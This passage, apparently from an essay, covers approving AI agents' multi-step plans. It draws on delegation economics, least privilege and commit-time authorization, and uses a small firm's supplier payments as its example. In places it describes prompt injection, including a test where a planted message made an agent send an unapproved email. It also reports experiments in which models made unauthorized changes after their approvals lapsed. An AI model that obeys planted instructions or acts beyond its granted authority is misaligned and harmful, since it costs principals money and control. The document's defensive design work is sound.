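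Other researchers measure more than time, though they study when an agent should ask a question, which differs slightly from when a person should inspect its work. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of asking against the mental effort it requires of the user, so a question with more at stake can justify a longer interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times an agent may interrupt and adds a penalty for questions that are demanding or poorly justified. Its formula subtracts the burden on the user's attention, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the value of the result. The weight is how much value the user would give up to avoid one unit of interruption, so somebody still has to choose it.

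### Steps that the agent cannot redo

The redo term causes the most trouble in the case of the small firm with three invoices. Suppose the agent handles the suppliers in order, with a single check after all nine steps, and the owner finds that the second step, the ledger entry for supplier A, was wrong. According to the formula, the agent should redo steps two to nine, including the payments to B and C, which would send out another 6,000 dollars. A sensible agent would skip the payments, but the formula treats them as repeatable, like edits to a photograph.

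Adding checks prevents only some wrong payments. Suppose the agent pays supplier B in two steps, preparing the transfer and then sending it. Each step is right with probability $p$, and a mistake in either produces a wrong payment. With one check at the end, the expected number of wrong payments before a right one is $2(1-p)/p$, or 0.22 at a success rate of 0.9. If the owner also checks the prepared transfer, the number falls to $(1-p)/p$, or 0.11. No schedule in the model can bring it lower, because even with the most frequent checks, the owner checks the payment itself only after the money has gone.

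This also changes which schedule is better. In the time-only calculation at 0.9, a single check came to 1.88 units and checking both steps came to 2.67. If each wrong payment also adds a loss equivalent to more than about seven units, checking both steps is better. Real transfers are much more reliable than 0.9, but a lost payment can also cost far more than seven short checks.

To prevent the remaining wrong payments, the owner has to see the exact payee and sum before the agent sends the money, and be able to refuse. The model doesn't include this kind of approval. It would matter even for a very reliable agent, because at a success rate of 0.99 the model's schedule for the 16-step task would let every step run before anyone checked.

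*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were, while 40 clearly described how the agent used its tools. The designers may have left details out, but a buyer who reads such a document often can't tell whether a check comes before or after the payment.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval for every irreversible action and generally not for reversible ones. Zhou and colleagues propose, as future work, compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The owner can combine the two approaches by requiring approval before irreversible steps and using the model to place checks among the reversible steps between them.

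### When only part of the plan is done

In the model, once the user has verified the first $i$ steps of a plan, the rest is a shorter task that begins at step $i+1$. The program has already stored the best next check for that position, so it can continue with the same schedule and needs to recompute only if the agent's remaining steps change. Zhou and colleagues also suggest starting with cautious estimates of the success rates and raising them as the user catches and corrects early mistakes, which would make later checks less frequent, but they didn't test this in the experiment.

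Suppose the bank refuses the payment to B after the agent has finished with A, and the agent decides to pay C next and then retry B. The program can instantly compute a new schedule of checks for those steps. But the model's only options are to carry out the next step or ask the user to verify the last one, and it treats every step in the plan as permitted, including steps the agent added after the owner approved the plan. The new schedule shows when the owner should check the payment to C, but success rates and checking times can't determine whether the agent still has authority to make that payment under the original approval.

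## Why would a principal approve more than the next step?

If the owner approved only one step at a time, nobody would have to ask whether the agent may still pay C. But approving more steps saves time, and the agent often learns things during the work that the principal didn't know beforehand. Suppose supplier C's 3,500 dollars didn't include delivery, and the right delivery charge, from zero to 1,000 dollars, depends on papers the agent will see only on the day of payment. With an *exact approval*, which fixes every action and its details in advance, the owner would have to guess the charge. A *bounded approval* sets limits and lets the agent choose within them, so the agent can use what it learns. But if training has made it favor closing invoices without a dispute, it may accept a charge that is too high.

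Economists have studied this trade-off since Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject, describes his setup. The principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and the agent, who alone observes the circumstances, picks one. The principal can't pay the agent more for better choices, so the principal can control the agent only by limiting which actions are permitted.

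### The best cap

Let $\theta$ be the right action, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 0.5 stands for a delivery charge of 500 dollars. If the agent takes action $a$, the principal loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$. Its preferred action also depends on $\theta$, but is always higher than the principal's by $b$, its bias.

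Holmström proved that the best permitted set in this case is an interval, as Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*. Because the agent errs only upward, the interval needs only a cap, $c$. The agent takes $\theta+b$ if the cap allows it and $c$ if not. The principal therefore loses $b^2$ when $\theta$ is below $c-b$, and $(c-\theta)^2$ when it is above. The expected loss is

$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}$$

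The derivative is $b^2-(1-c)^2$, which is zero at $c = 1-b$. With that cap, the expected loss is $b^2-\tfrac{4}{3}b^3$. The cap binds when $\theta$ lies between $1-2b$ and 1, and the average of those values is $1-b$. The best cap is therefore the action the principal would choose knowing only that the agent had reached the cap.

| Bias $b$ | Best cap | Expected loss with the cap | With a free hand | With one fixed action (0.5) |
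|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.1, most of the gain comes from letting the agent choose, and capping its choice adds a little more. At 0.3, letting the agent choose without a cap is worse than fixing the action, but a capped agent does better than either. By 0.5, the cap is so low that the agent always chooses it, so discretion adds no value.

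The limit in a combined approval should therefore be lower than the highest figure the agent could justify. With a bias of 100 dollars, the owner should cap the delivery charge at 900, although the right charge could be 1,000. A cap of 1,000 would raise the expected loss to 0.0093. The lower cap sometimes prevents a payment that both sides would want. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) explains that the principal should still keep it because the agent would use a higher limit too often. Holmström's principal can't check the agent's reasons, but an owner who can read the delivery papers could keep the cap and have the agent ask for an exact approval to go above it.

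The bias matters only relative to how much the principal doesn't know. If the right charge could vary by only 200 dollars, a bias of 100 would make discretion worthless. The owner already knows the amounts on the three original invoices, so she has no reason to let the agent choose them, even if one approval covers all three.

### Better and worse information

A list of permitted actions can work better than a cap. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent prefers an action 0.1 higher than the right one. If the principal permits only those two actions, the agent picks the one nearer its preference, which is the right one, so the expected loss is zero. Under the best cap, the agent takes 0.5 when 0.4 is right, for an expected loss of 0.005. An owner who can list the possible sums should therefore do so instead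 of setting a cap.

A principal may also have no idea how likely each circumstance is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. For biases up to one half, no fixed set of permitted actions does better by this measure than letting the agent choose freely. The best rule sets limits at random. It permits a low default action, forbids a range just above it, and sometimes permits a range of higher actions beyond that. The agent leaves the default only when circumstances call for a much higher action. At a bias of 0.5, this rule lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.17, but at 0.1 the improvement is about a hundredth of one percent, which is hardly enough to justify setting spending limits at random.

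### One budget for several decisions

A limit on the total can work better than a separate limit on each decision. Kleiner considers two decisions whose right actions are independent and uniformly distributed, and an agent with the same upward bias in both. If the bias is one half or more, separate limits leave no useful discretion. The principal does better by fixing the sum of the two actions and letting the agent divide it.

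This works because the agent wants more of both but can't have it. Suppose the principal fixes the total at 1, the expected sum. The agent's best choice for the first decision is then

$$a_1 = \theta_1 + \frac{1-\theta_1-\theta_2}{2}$$

The same holds for the second decision, so the expected loss per decision is $1/24$, or about 0.0417, however biased the agent is. With $n$ decisions and a total fixed in the same way, it is $1/(12n)$. At a bias of 0.3, a fixed total for two decisions beats separate caps, which have an expected loss of 0.0540 per decision. At a bias of 0.1, a fixed total must cover at least ten decisions to beat separate caps. For two decisions and a bias below one half, Kleiner finds a better rule than either, which lets the agent trade one action against the other at a varying rate.

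A fixed total helps less if the agent favors one supplier, because it can still shift money to that supplier from the others. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows every right action before it chooses any. An agent that pays suppliers one after another may spend too much of the budget before it learns what the last one needs.

### Formal and real authority

A principal can also try to keep control by reserving the final decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal who can't assess a proposal may still do best to accept it if the agent's aims are close enough to their own. The agent then has real authority even though the principal gives the final approval.

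In their model, the principal learns enough to judge the options with probability $E$, and the agent with probability $e$. The principal's favorite project is worth $B$. The agent's favorite gives the principal an expected $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ measures how well their aims agree. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, a principal who keeps formal authority can expect

$$EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$$

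and one who gives it away can expect $e\alpha B + (1-e)EB$. The difference is $Ee(1-\alpha)B$. The right to overrule the agent therefore matters only when both understand the options and prefer different ones.

Suppose the owner understands one plan in five, the agent works out a plan nine times in ten, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. Keeping the final decision is then worth $0.036B$, before counting reading time. In 72 percent of cases, the owner approves a plan without understanding it. Both probabilities are fixed here, but in the full model each side adjusts its effort to the other's.

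Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes of this loss of control, and anyone facing dozens of approval prompts knows both. They also describe a case in which one of the options would be harmful, so an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent provides verifiable evidence that rules that option out. For example, an owner who can't follow the whole payment plan can still require evidence that the payees and amounts match the invoices.

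*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if the managers keep formal sign-off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), an approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise, the person may end up responsible for results they couldn't control. Splitting a plan into nine approval prompts doesn't help if the owner can't judge any of them.

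### Paying for the option to stop

A principal can also commit in stages. Investors in young companies often release money in installments as the company reaches agreed milestones. Suppose a project costs 10,000 dollars and is equally likely to return 24,000 or nothing. An investor who commits the full sum at the start gains 2,000 on average. If spending the first 2,000 shows whether the project will succeed, the investor can withhold the other 8,000 when it won't, and the average gain rises to 6,000. The option to stop is worth 4,000 dollars, so staging is worthwhile if the added delay and reviews cost less than that.

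The option has value only if the early result provides evidence about the later steps. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone has tampered with the firm's list of bank details, so that all three supplier payments would go to the wrong account and be lost. If the agent pays B first and waits for B to confirm receipt, 2,500 dollars is at risk instead of 10,000. This saves 150 dollars on average, so the wait is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But if errors in the suppliers' details are independent, B's confirmation gives the owner no reason to change the plan for A and C.

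Aghion and Tirole describe a related arrangement called *contingent delegation*. The agent starts without approval, and the principal reviews the work later and can stop it. Because overruling the agent is harder at that point, the principal lets small disagreements stand and steps in only when there is a lot to gain. This suits a draft report, which the agent can rewrite with some extra work, but not a payment that the firm can't recover.

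### Error and manipulation

Holmström's agent knows the right action and deliberately chooses a higher one. A software agent may instead misread an invoice or follow instructions an attacker has planted in it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) distinguishes between wrong beliefs and different values. It finds that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment when values differ, but that delegating in a particular context can make sense even with moderate misalignment. This is a reason to approve supplier payments but not everything the agent might do with the firm's bank account.

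Honest errors change the best limits only a little. Suppose the agent wants what the principal wants but misjudges the right action by 0.1, upward or downward with equal probability. If it takes the nearest permitted action whenever its choice falls outside the limits, the best interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the expected loss is again 0.0087. The cap is the same as for a biased agent, but there is now also a floor. Laussel and Long (2019) also find a floor and a cap for politicians whose preferences voters don't know. Limits are even more useful against an occasional huge error, such as an extra zero in a payment, because they can stop it without affecting the agent's usual choices.

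Manipulation calls for tighter limits. An attacker who controls the agent typically wants as much money as possible, whatever the right payment is. As *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) points out, an interval of permitted actions draws no information from an agent whose preferences don't depend on the circumstances. The hijacked agent simply takes the highest permitted sum. If this happens with probability $q$ and the agent otherwise has bias $b$, the best cap satisfies

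$$(1-q)\left[(1-c)^2-b^2\right] = 2q\left(c-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

At a bias of 0.1, a 1 percent chance of hijacking lowers the best cap from 0.90 to 0.87, and a 5 percent chance lowers it to 0.80. An owner should therefore allow less discretion when the agent reads documents from outsiders. A cap on the amount does not prevent the agent from sending a permitted sum to the wrong account, so the approval also has to name the payees.

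Another way to contain a hostile agent is to limit how much of the work it can influence. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a medical AI that may be helpful or hostile. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that singles out 1 percent of patients, it can cause wrongful treatment of at most 1 percent. Letting it influence more patients increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The protection is weaker when about half the patients need treatment, because a hostile AI can then recommend treating the other 99 percent.

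### Who should get more discretion?

Whether a principal should give broader approvals to agents that do well in tests depends on how the agents' capability relates to their bias. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the same squared losses to study AI agents whose bias and capability are both unknown. An agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more capable. If more capable agents are also less biased, the principal can match each agent's permitted actions to its test results and do as well as if it knew the agent's bias and capability. If more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the principal should give every agent the same permitted set. Which case describes current models is an empirical question. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) similarly finds that a single cap for all agents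 is best if the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large misses are harmful enough.

The argument that broader authority encourages initiative applies less well to software agents than to people. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people put more effort into learning about a decision when they expect to make it themselves. Ball and Gao show that a principal may gain by forbidding the action an uninformed agent would choose, because this gives the agent a reason to investigate. A principal can instruct a software agent to read the delivery papers without promising it more authority. The agent may still skip them, but requiring it to attach the papers to its payment request addresses that problem more directly than a broader approval would.

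## How can a broad approval be kept within least privilege?

A 900-dollar cap on the delivery charge protects the owner only if something enforces it when the agent pays. Enforcement can be hard because the owner may approve only three named payments while the agent's bank login can still pay anyone.

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) apply to broad approvals. *Least privilege* requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during recovery and shutdown, so that no access bypasses the limits.

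Both rules are harder to apply when one approval covers a whole plan. Least privilege doesn't specify whether "the job" is the whole plan or the current step. If it is the whole plan, the easiest way to set up the nine-step invoice run is to give the agent access to the bank, the ledger and the mailbox at the start and revoke it all at the end. The agent needs the bank for only three of the nine steps, but it could move money at any point in the run, including while it reads a supplier's reply that contains an attacker's instructions.

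The owner's approval is also a remembered authority check, since she decides once and the system relies on her decision later. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be skeptical of remembering such checks to save time, because the authority may have changed since. They were thinking of machine time, and a combined approval saves a person's time, but the risk is the same. Another of their principles is that protection must be easy to use, so that people apply it correctly, which counts against asking the owner nine times. They described these principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

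The owner can still approve several steps at once, with a separate credential issued for each step. A *credential* is whatever the agent shows a service to prove what it may do, such as a password or an access token. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to calculate a total and then email it. During the first step, the agent should have access only to the calculator. Limiting access by step only helps if the plan was reasonable to begin with.

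### Choosing the plan

An agent's plan can need more permissions than its task does. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing the report in their example. One processes the approved records on the user's own machine. The other retrieves a broader set of records and sends them to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all its permissions, so a program that trims unnecessary ones would have nothing to remove. But if the first plan produces an equally good report, the task didn't require disclosing those records to the service.

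Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. For a goal $g$, let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the set of plans that reach a required quality $q$. Let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires and $G$ the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

The agent's plan has to be good enough and require nothing beyond what the principal has already granted. If several plans qualify, the agent should compare how much access and disclosure each involves, how much it costs to run and how much work it makes for the user. If none qualifies, the agent can propose a specific extension of the grant, offer a more modest result or ask the user what she wants.

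When approving a plan, the owner usually sees only what the agent has proposed. If the agent proposes to upload a year of bank statements to a reconciliation service to settle three invoices, the approval screen can list every permission accurately and still not show that the three invoices and a payment tool would have been enough. The agent may also need to explore before it can plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest approving limited exploration first and treating any wider access as a separate request.

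Even with the plan fixed, the smallest sufficient grant may not be unique. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish what each of their permissions allows. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8 to 33.3 percent of the tasks had at least two minimal grants, neither a subset of the other. On Google's services, the figure was 3.2 percent. In one Google case, an agent that must read a project's metadata can get either a permission covering 286 operations, some of which change data, in 10 services, or a read-only permission covering 565 operations in 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about damage or disclosure.

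When Xu gave six frontier models lists of minimal and larger grants, they picked a minimal one in 99 percent of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1 percent of the decisions, another option on the list matched or beat the chosen grant on all four of Xu's risk measures, which count operations, writes, services reached and administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That seems right when the alternatives differ in kind, but it gives the approver more to read. The tasks came from the tables, not from real agents' work, so nobody knows how often an approver would face such a choice.

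Permissions that look harmless one at a time can also be harmful together. Suppose one agent in the firm may update the supplier list and another may pay whoever is on it. Neither can send money to a stranger alone, but the first can change an account number that the second then uses. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a chart that links two agents if their combined reach exceeds a threshold set by the firm and either they can message each other or one can write something the other reads. The firm then judges each agent by everything it could influence along those links. The screen is deliberately cautious, because a link shows only that influence is possible. Issuing permissions one step at a time wouldn't solve the problem, since the altered account number would still be in the list when the payment step began.

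### Limits that never reach the credential

Even if the owner has approved a sensible plan with clear limits, the system can lose some of those limits when it turns them into credentials and checks. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system records the content and recipient correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as genuine and will deliver any message to anyone, so the user's two limits are lost even though each component followed its own rules.

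Standing rules lose the user's intended limits in the same way. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while working in a folder of sales documents. The user has only that folder in mind, but the tool can still search the whole home directory. A standing permission for a general file tool can cover both listing and deleting files, because the system records only the tool's name.

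Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a containment condition. Everything that the credentials and checks let the agent do must be something the approved policy permits:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, and $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is the set of all effects those controls would allow, and $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects the policy permits. The function $\alpha$ translates the effects in $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ into the policy's terms, for example by turning a call to the mail service into "sent the summary to Alice". A general mail credential also allows "sent the summary to Bob", which the policy doesn't permit, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob.

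The condition rules out only controls that are looser than the policy. Stricter controls satisfy it, though they may block useful work. For a limit on a total, such as 10,000 dollars across three payments, the system has to compare whole sequences of actions, because each payment could be acceptable on its own even if the total exceeds the limit.

This works only if the translation $\alpha$ is right. For example, an update could make a tool forward data to an outside service without changing the tool's name or inputs. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an explicit description of the resources it can touch, the data it can send and the changes it can make. The system would compare this description with the approval before each call. Somebody has to keep the descriptions current, and if one omits an effect, the check won't block that effect.

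Bounded approvals add a difficulty because the agent has to fill in details the owner left open. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that settles a choice within the grant and information that would widen the grant. The agent may use a trusted directory to find Alice's address, but a request in a retrieved document doesn't authorize it to send Bob a copy. The firm faces a similar problem when an invoice lists new bank details. The account number determines who gets the money, even though the agent might treat it as a detail of an approved payment. The safer rule is for the agent to accept account numbers only from the firm's own supplier list and to take any change back to the owner.

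### The action and its description

A correct limit is useless if the system checks it against the agent's description of a step instead of the request the agent sends. The agent may describe a step as "pay supplier B's invoice" but send the bank a different account number. The approval therefore has to fix the payee's account, the amount and the type of operation, and the bank's side of the system has to compare these with the request before carrying it out.

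*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term *commit-time authorization* for a check at the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. Security advisories for agent products describe approvals that did not cover the action that ran, or that stayed in force after the facts behind them changed. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that an action can remain formally permitted after its justification has lapsed, for instance because the evidence for it is out of date.

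The check has to find one approval that meets every requirement. Santos-Grueiro's example uses support tickets, but the same problem can arise with suppliers. Suppose the owner approves a payment to supplier B while version 7 of B's record is current. B's bank details then change, which creates version 8. The owner approves a payment under version 8 and then withdraws that approval. If the system checks separately whether some approval is still in force and whether some approval matches the current record, both checks pass. The version 7 approval satisfies the first and the withdrawn version 8 approval satisfies the second, but no approval now in force covers a payment to the new account.

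Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that agents can't be relied on to confirm their own authority before acting, though that would be the simpler approach. Five models carried out tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or some fact it depended on changed partway through. Without notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. When the models could look up the status themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34 runs and made two unauthorized changes, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12 and made 22. The models had no way to detect some of the unannounced changes, so the results without notice don't measure carelessness, but they do show why the service that makes the change should check the approval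 itself.

The approval and the action often belong to different services, such as the firm's approval tool and its bank. In that case, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived permission for one exact action, which the other service uses up as it acts. The permission can remain valid briefly after the owner withdraws the approval, so making withdrawals take effect immediately would require closer coordination between the two services.

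### Guarded commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in one design. Its main example is a coding agent that wants to merge its changes into a protected codebase, an action the paper treats as irreversible. A reviewer looks at the changes, the test results and the relevant rules. The system records the decision and the evidence the reviewer saw in a ledger, a log where it can add entries but not alter old ones. A separate component, the *commit adapter*, holds the only credential that can perform the merge, so the agent can request the merge but can't perform it.

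Before acting, the adapter requires four conditions:

1. The run passed through the right approval. The system compares the path it recorded with the plan it validated beforehand, so an approval on one branch of the plan does not cover an action on another.
2. The decision belongs to the current transaction's rules and records. The system fixes the policy version and the visible part of the ledger at the start, and a decision made under a different version doesn't count.
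3. The content is what the reviewer approved. The adapter compares its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does, with the one in the record. If the reviewer edited the content, the record includes fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter uses only the result.
4. Any reused or automatic decision has passed the tests for reuse or automation.

If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. A problem with the decision can go back to a person, while a problem with the path goes back to plan validation.

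For the invoices, the adapter would hold the bank credential. The design guards one action per transaction and lets the adapter use a decision only once per transaction. The owner could therefore approve a single payment file that lists A, B and C with their amounts and account numbers. If the agent is to send the payments separately, the system would need a way to derive three records from one approval. The reuse that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe doesn't cover this, because it applies to a repeated case and not to the parts of a plan.

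None of the conditions can establish that the reviewer made a good decision. The design also fails if the agent can take the same action by another route, which is a practical problem today. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials. A firm would have to remove those credentials, or block the agent's network access to the bank, before the adapter's checks could protect anything.

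### Reusing an earlier decision

Suppose an agent submits a code change identical to one that a reviewer approved last week. Under the guarded-commit design, the system may reuse the decision if three conditions hold. The policy version must be the same. The new case must match the old one exactly after the system removes irrelevant differences, such as the order of listed files. The original reviewer's credentials must meet the current requirement and must either still be valid or have been valid for a period that covers the reuse.

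The system then writes a new record that points back to the original decision, and the adapter checks it like any other record. A reused decision can't be the source for another reuse. Each reuse must lead back to a person's decision or to an automatic rule that the policy allows. If any test fails, the system asks a person.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated how many reviews this would save by replaying 271,035 records of past decisions about code changes, machine translations and writing suggestions. They also tried adding rules that automatically skip review for documentation-only changes and for short translations that seem low-risk. A disagreement is a case where the system's decision would have differed from the recorded human decision.

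| Workload | Records | Reviews skipped by reuse | Disagreements, share of all records | Skipped with rules added | Disagreements with rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% (no rule) | 27.6% |

Reuse is safest in code review, where it saves almost no work. It saves more in the other two workloads, but reviewers would have decided too many of the skipped cases differently. Among the additional translation reviews that the automatic rule skipped, the disagreement rate was about 63 percent, and Bindschaedler and colleagues call the rule unsafe. A disagreement isn't always a mistake, since an editor may polish an acceptable translation, but a rate this high leaves little reason to trust the rule.

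Part of the difference may come from how the system decides that two cases are the same. For code, it compares the change and the test results. For translations, it compares the source text, the language pair and the policy version, but not the draft translation, so approval of a good draft could carry over to a bad one. The writing workload has the same gap, because the system compares the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion.

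The replay shows that the records can be constructed, and it reproduced the stored fingerprint in all 252,386 cases that had one. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their design with any deployed approval system, so there is no evidence yet that it would prevent more bad actions than, for example, GitHub's existing branch protections. The public data also contained no reviewer credentials, so the reuse figures show only how often cases repeat, and a real system might be able to reuse fewer decisions.

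Payments are a poor fit for this kind of reuse. If the comparison includes the invoice number, a paid invoice exactly matches only itself, and the firm should not pay it twice. If it leaves the number out, last month's approval could release this month's payment without anyone looking at the new invoice.

### One credential or many

The commit adapter protects the irreversible steps, but the firm still has to decide how much access the agent has for the other steps, and for how long. Many companies give an agent all the permissions that an employee in the same role might need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured the benefit of limiting permissions by task instead, using 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with 15 kinds of permission. Compared with granting every permission, role limits reduced risk-weighted exposure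 by 27.9 percent. Adding a model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4 percent. That figure overstates the useful reduction because it includes permissions the model should not have removed.

Going from the task to the single step removes more. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, count one unit of exposure for every permission the agent could use at a step but doesn't need there. If $A_t$ is the set of permissions within the agent's reach at step $t$ and $P_t$ the set it needs, the total over $T$ steps is

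$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |A_t \setminus P_t|$$

A workflow might read a file, change a setting and send a message, with one permission for each step. An agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two it doesn't need at each step, or six in total across the workflow. If it gets each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the total is $0+1+2=3$. If each permission expires when its step ends, the total is zero. For the nine-step invoice plan, with a separate permission for each payment, entry and email, the corresponding totals are 72, 36 and zero.

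| How the agent gets its permissions | Three steps | Nine invoice steps | Average of 12 simulated workflows | Part of that average left over from finished steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 6 | 72 | 26 | 13 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 3 | 36 | 13 | 13 |
| Each for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Issuing permissions just in time removes the exposure before each permission's first use, but the exposure afterwards stays the same unless the system also takes the permission back. A small test with Qwen2 7B, a weak model by current standards, used a planted message instructing the agent to send a second email after the approved one. The agent sent the second email in all nine runs in which it still had the permission and in none of the three in which the permission had expired. It completed its real task in every run.

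These zeros are a best case because the simulation specified in advance which permission each step required, and a real system would sometimes get this wrong. Expiry also doesn't prevent misuse during the step, so a short lifetime doesn't replace naming the recipient.

Using Google's tables, Xu found that choosing permissions one step at a time reached the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5 percent of 23,448 generated cases. Step-by-step requests can still add up to more access than a choice made for the whole plan, because each request ignores the later ones.

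The delay is small if no person has to answer. Santos-Grueiro's check adds less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds, so nine steps would take about half a second. The wait is longer if a language model has to decide what each step needs. Noyan cites 0.6 to 1.0 seconds before Claude Haiku 4.5 begins to answer, or between five and nine seconds for nine steps. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took at least 16 seconds over a single decision. Almost all of the delay that people associate with fine-grained control therefore comes from asking a person, who in this case has already answered by approving the plan.

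The agent needs a credential to request the others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a starting credential that proves only which program is making the request and carries no authority to act. Otherwise the firm would replace one powerful credential with another that could be used to obtain everything.

Failures are the more serious problem. In Noyan's test, the model that predicted permissions withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a necessary permission in 11 percent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10 percent of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, and no setting of either model met both requirements. An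 empirical study cited in *Trust Is Not a Score* also found that frontier models both omit permissions the work needs and grant ones it doesn't, so making the model stricter or more lenient reduces one error only by increasing the other.

Approving a detailed plan can help because less has to be guessed. Noyan's models had to infer the permissions from a short task description, whereas a plan that lists its steps, payees and amounts already contains most of the information needed to set them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach in a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The agent would declare what it intends to do and then receive a narrow, time-limited grant. The firm could also compare the declaration with what the agent did.

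A missing permission does more harm the later the system discovers it. With a single credential for the whole plan, the system can discover the gap before the first step. If it works out each permission only when the step arrives, it may discover the gap after the agent has paid A. The owner should therefore approve once, and the system should check that all nine steps fit within that approval before the agent pays anyone, then issue the permissions one at a time. When the bank later refuses the payment to B, the agent does not yet have permission to pay C, and the system must determine whether the original approval still justifies issuing it.

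## Which steps can share one approval?

Whether the owner's approval still covers the payment to C depends partly on why the nine steps shared an approval. If she saw them as three separate errands, the bank's refusal to pay B doesn't affect the payment to C. If she wanted all three suppliers paid or none, the agent should stop. Six criteria help decide which steps can share an approval, though each has at least one case where applying it strictly gives a silly answer.

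### One decision

Steps that share one approval should serve a single decision that the principal would recognise as hers. Zhou and Zhang point out that several tool calls may carry out one decision the user has already approved, and that another call needs no new approval if it stays within that decision. To pay supplier A, for example, the agent may have to log in to the bank, look up an account number, prepare a transfer and send it. The owner only has to decide whether to make the payment, and if she had to approve each step, she would mostly be answering questions about the bank's software.

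The agent shouldn't choose how the decision is described, because a broad enough description covers almost any step. "Put the supplier accounts in order" covers the three payments, but also changing C's bank details. The owner should see the list of steps as well as the purpose, and any step that would surprise her belongs to a different decision.

Similar steps can share one approval if the same question decides each of them and the approver can reject one while approving the rest. For example, a manager who signs off thirty lunch receipts with one signature makes thirty decisions, but wouldn't want thirty prompts, because one rule (say, under 25 dollars and on a working day) settles them all.

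### Exact and bounded details

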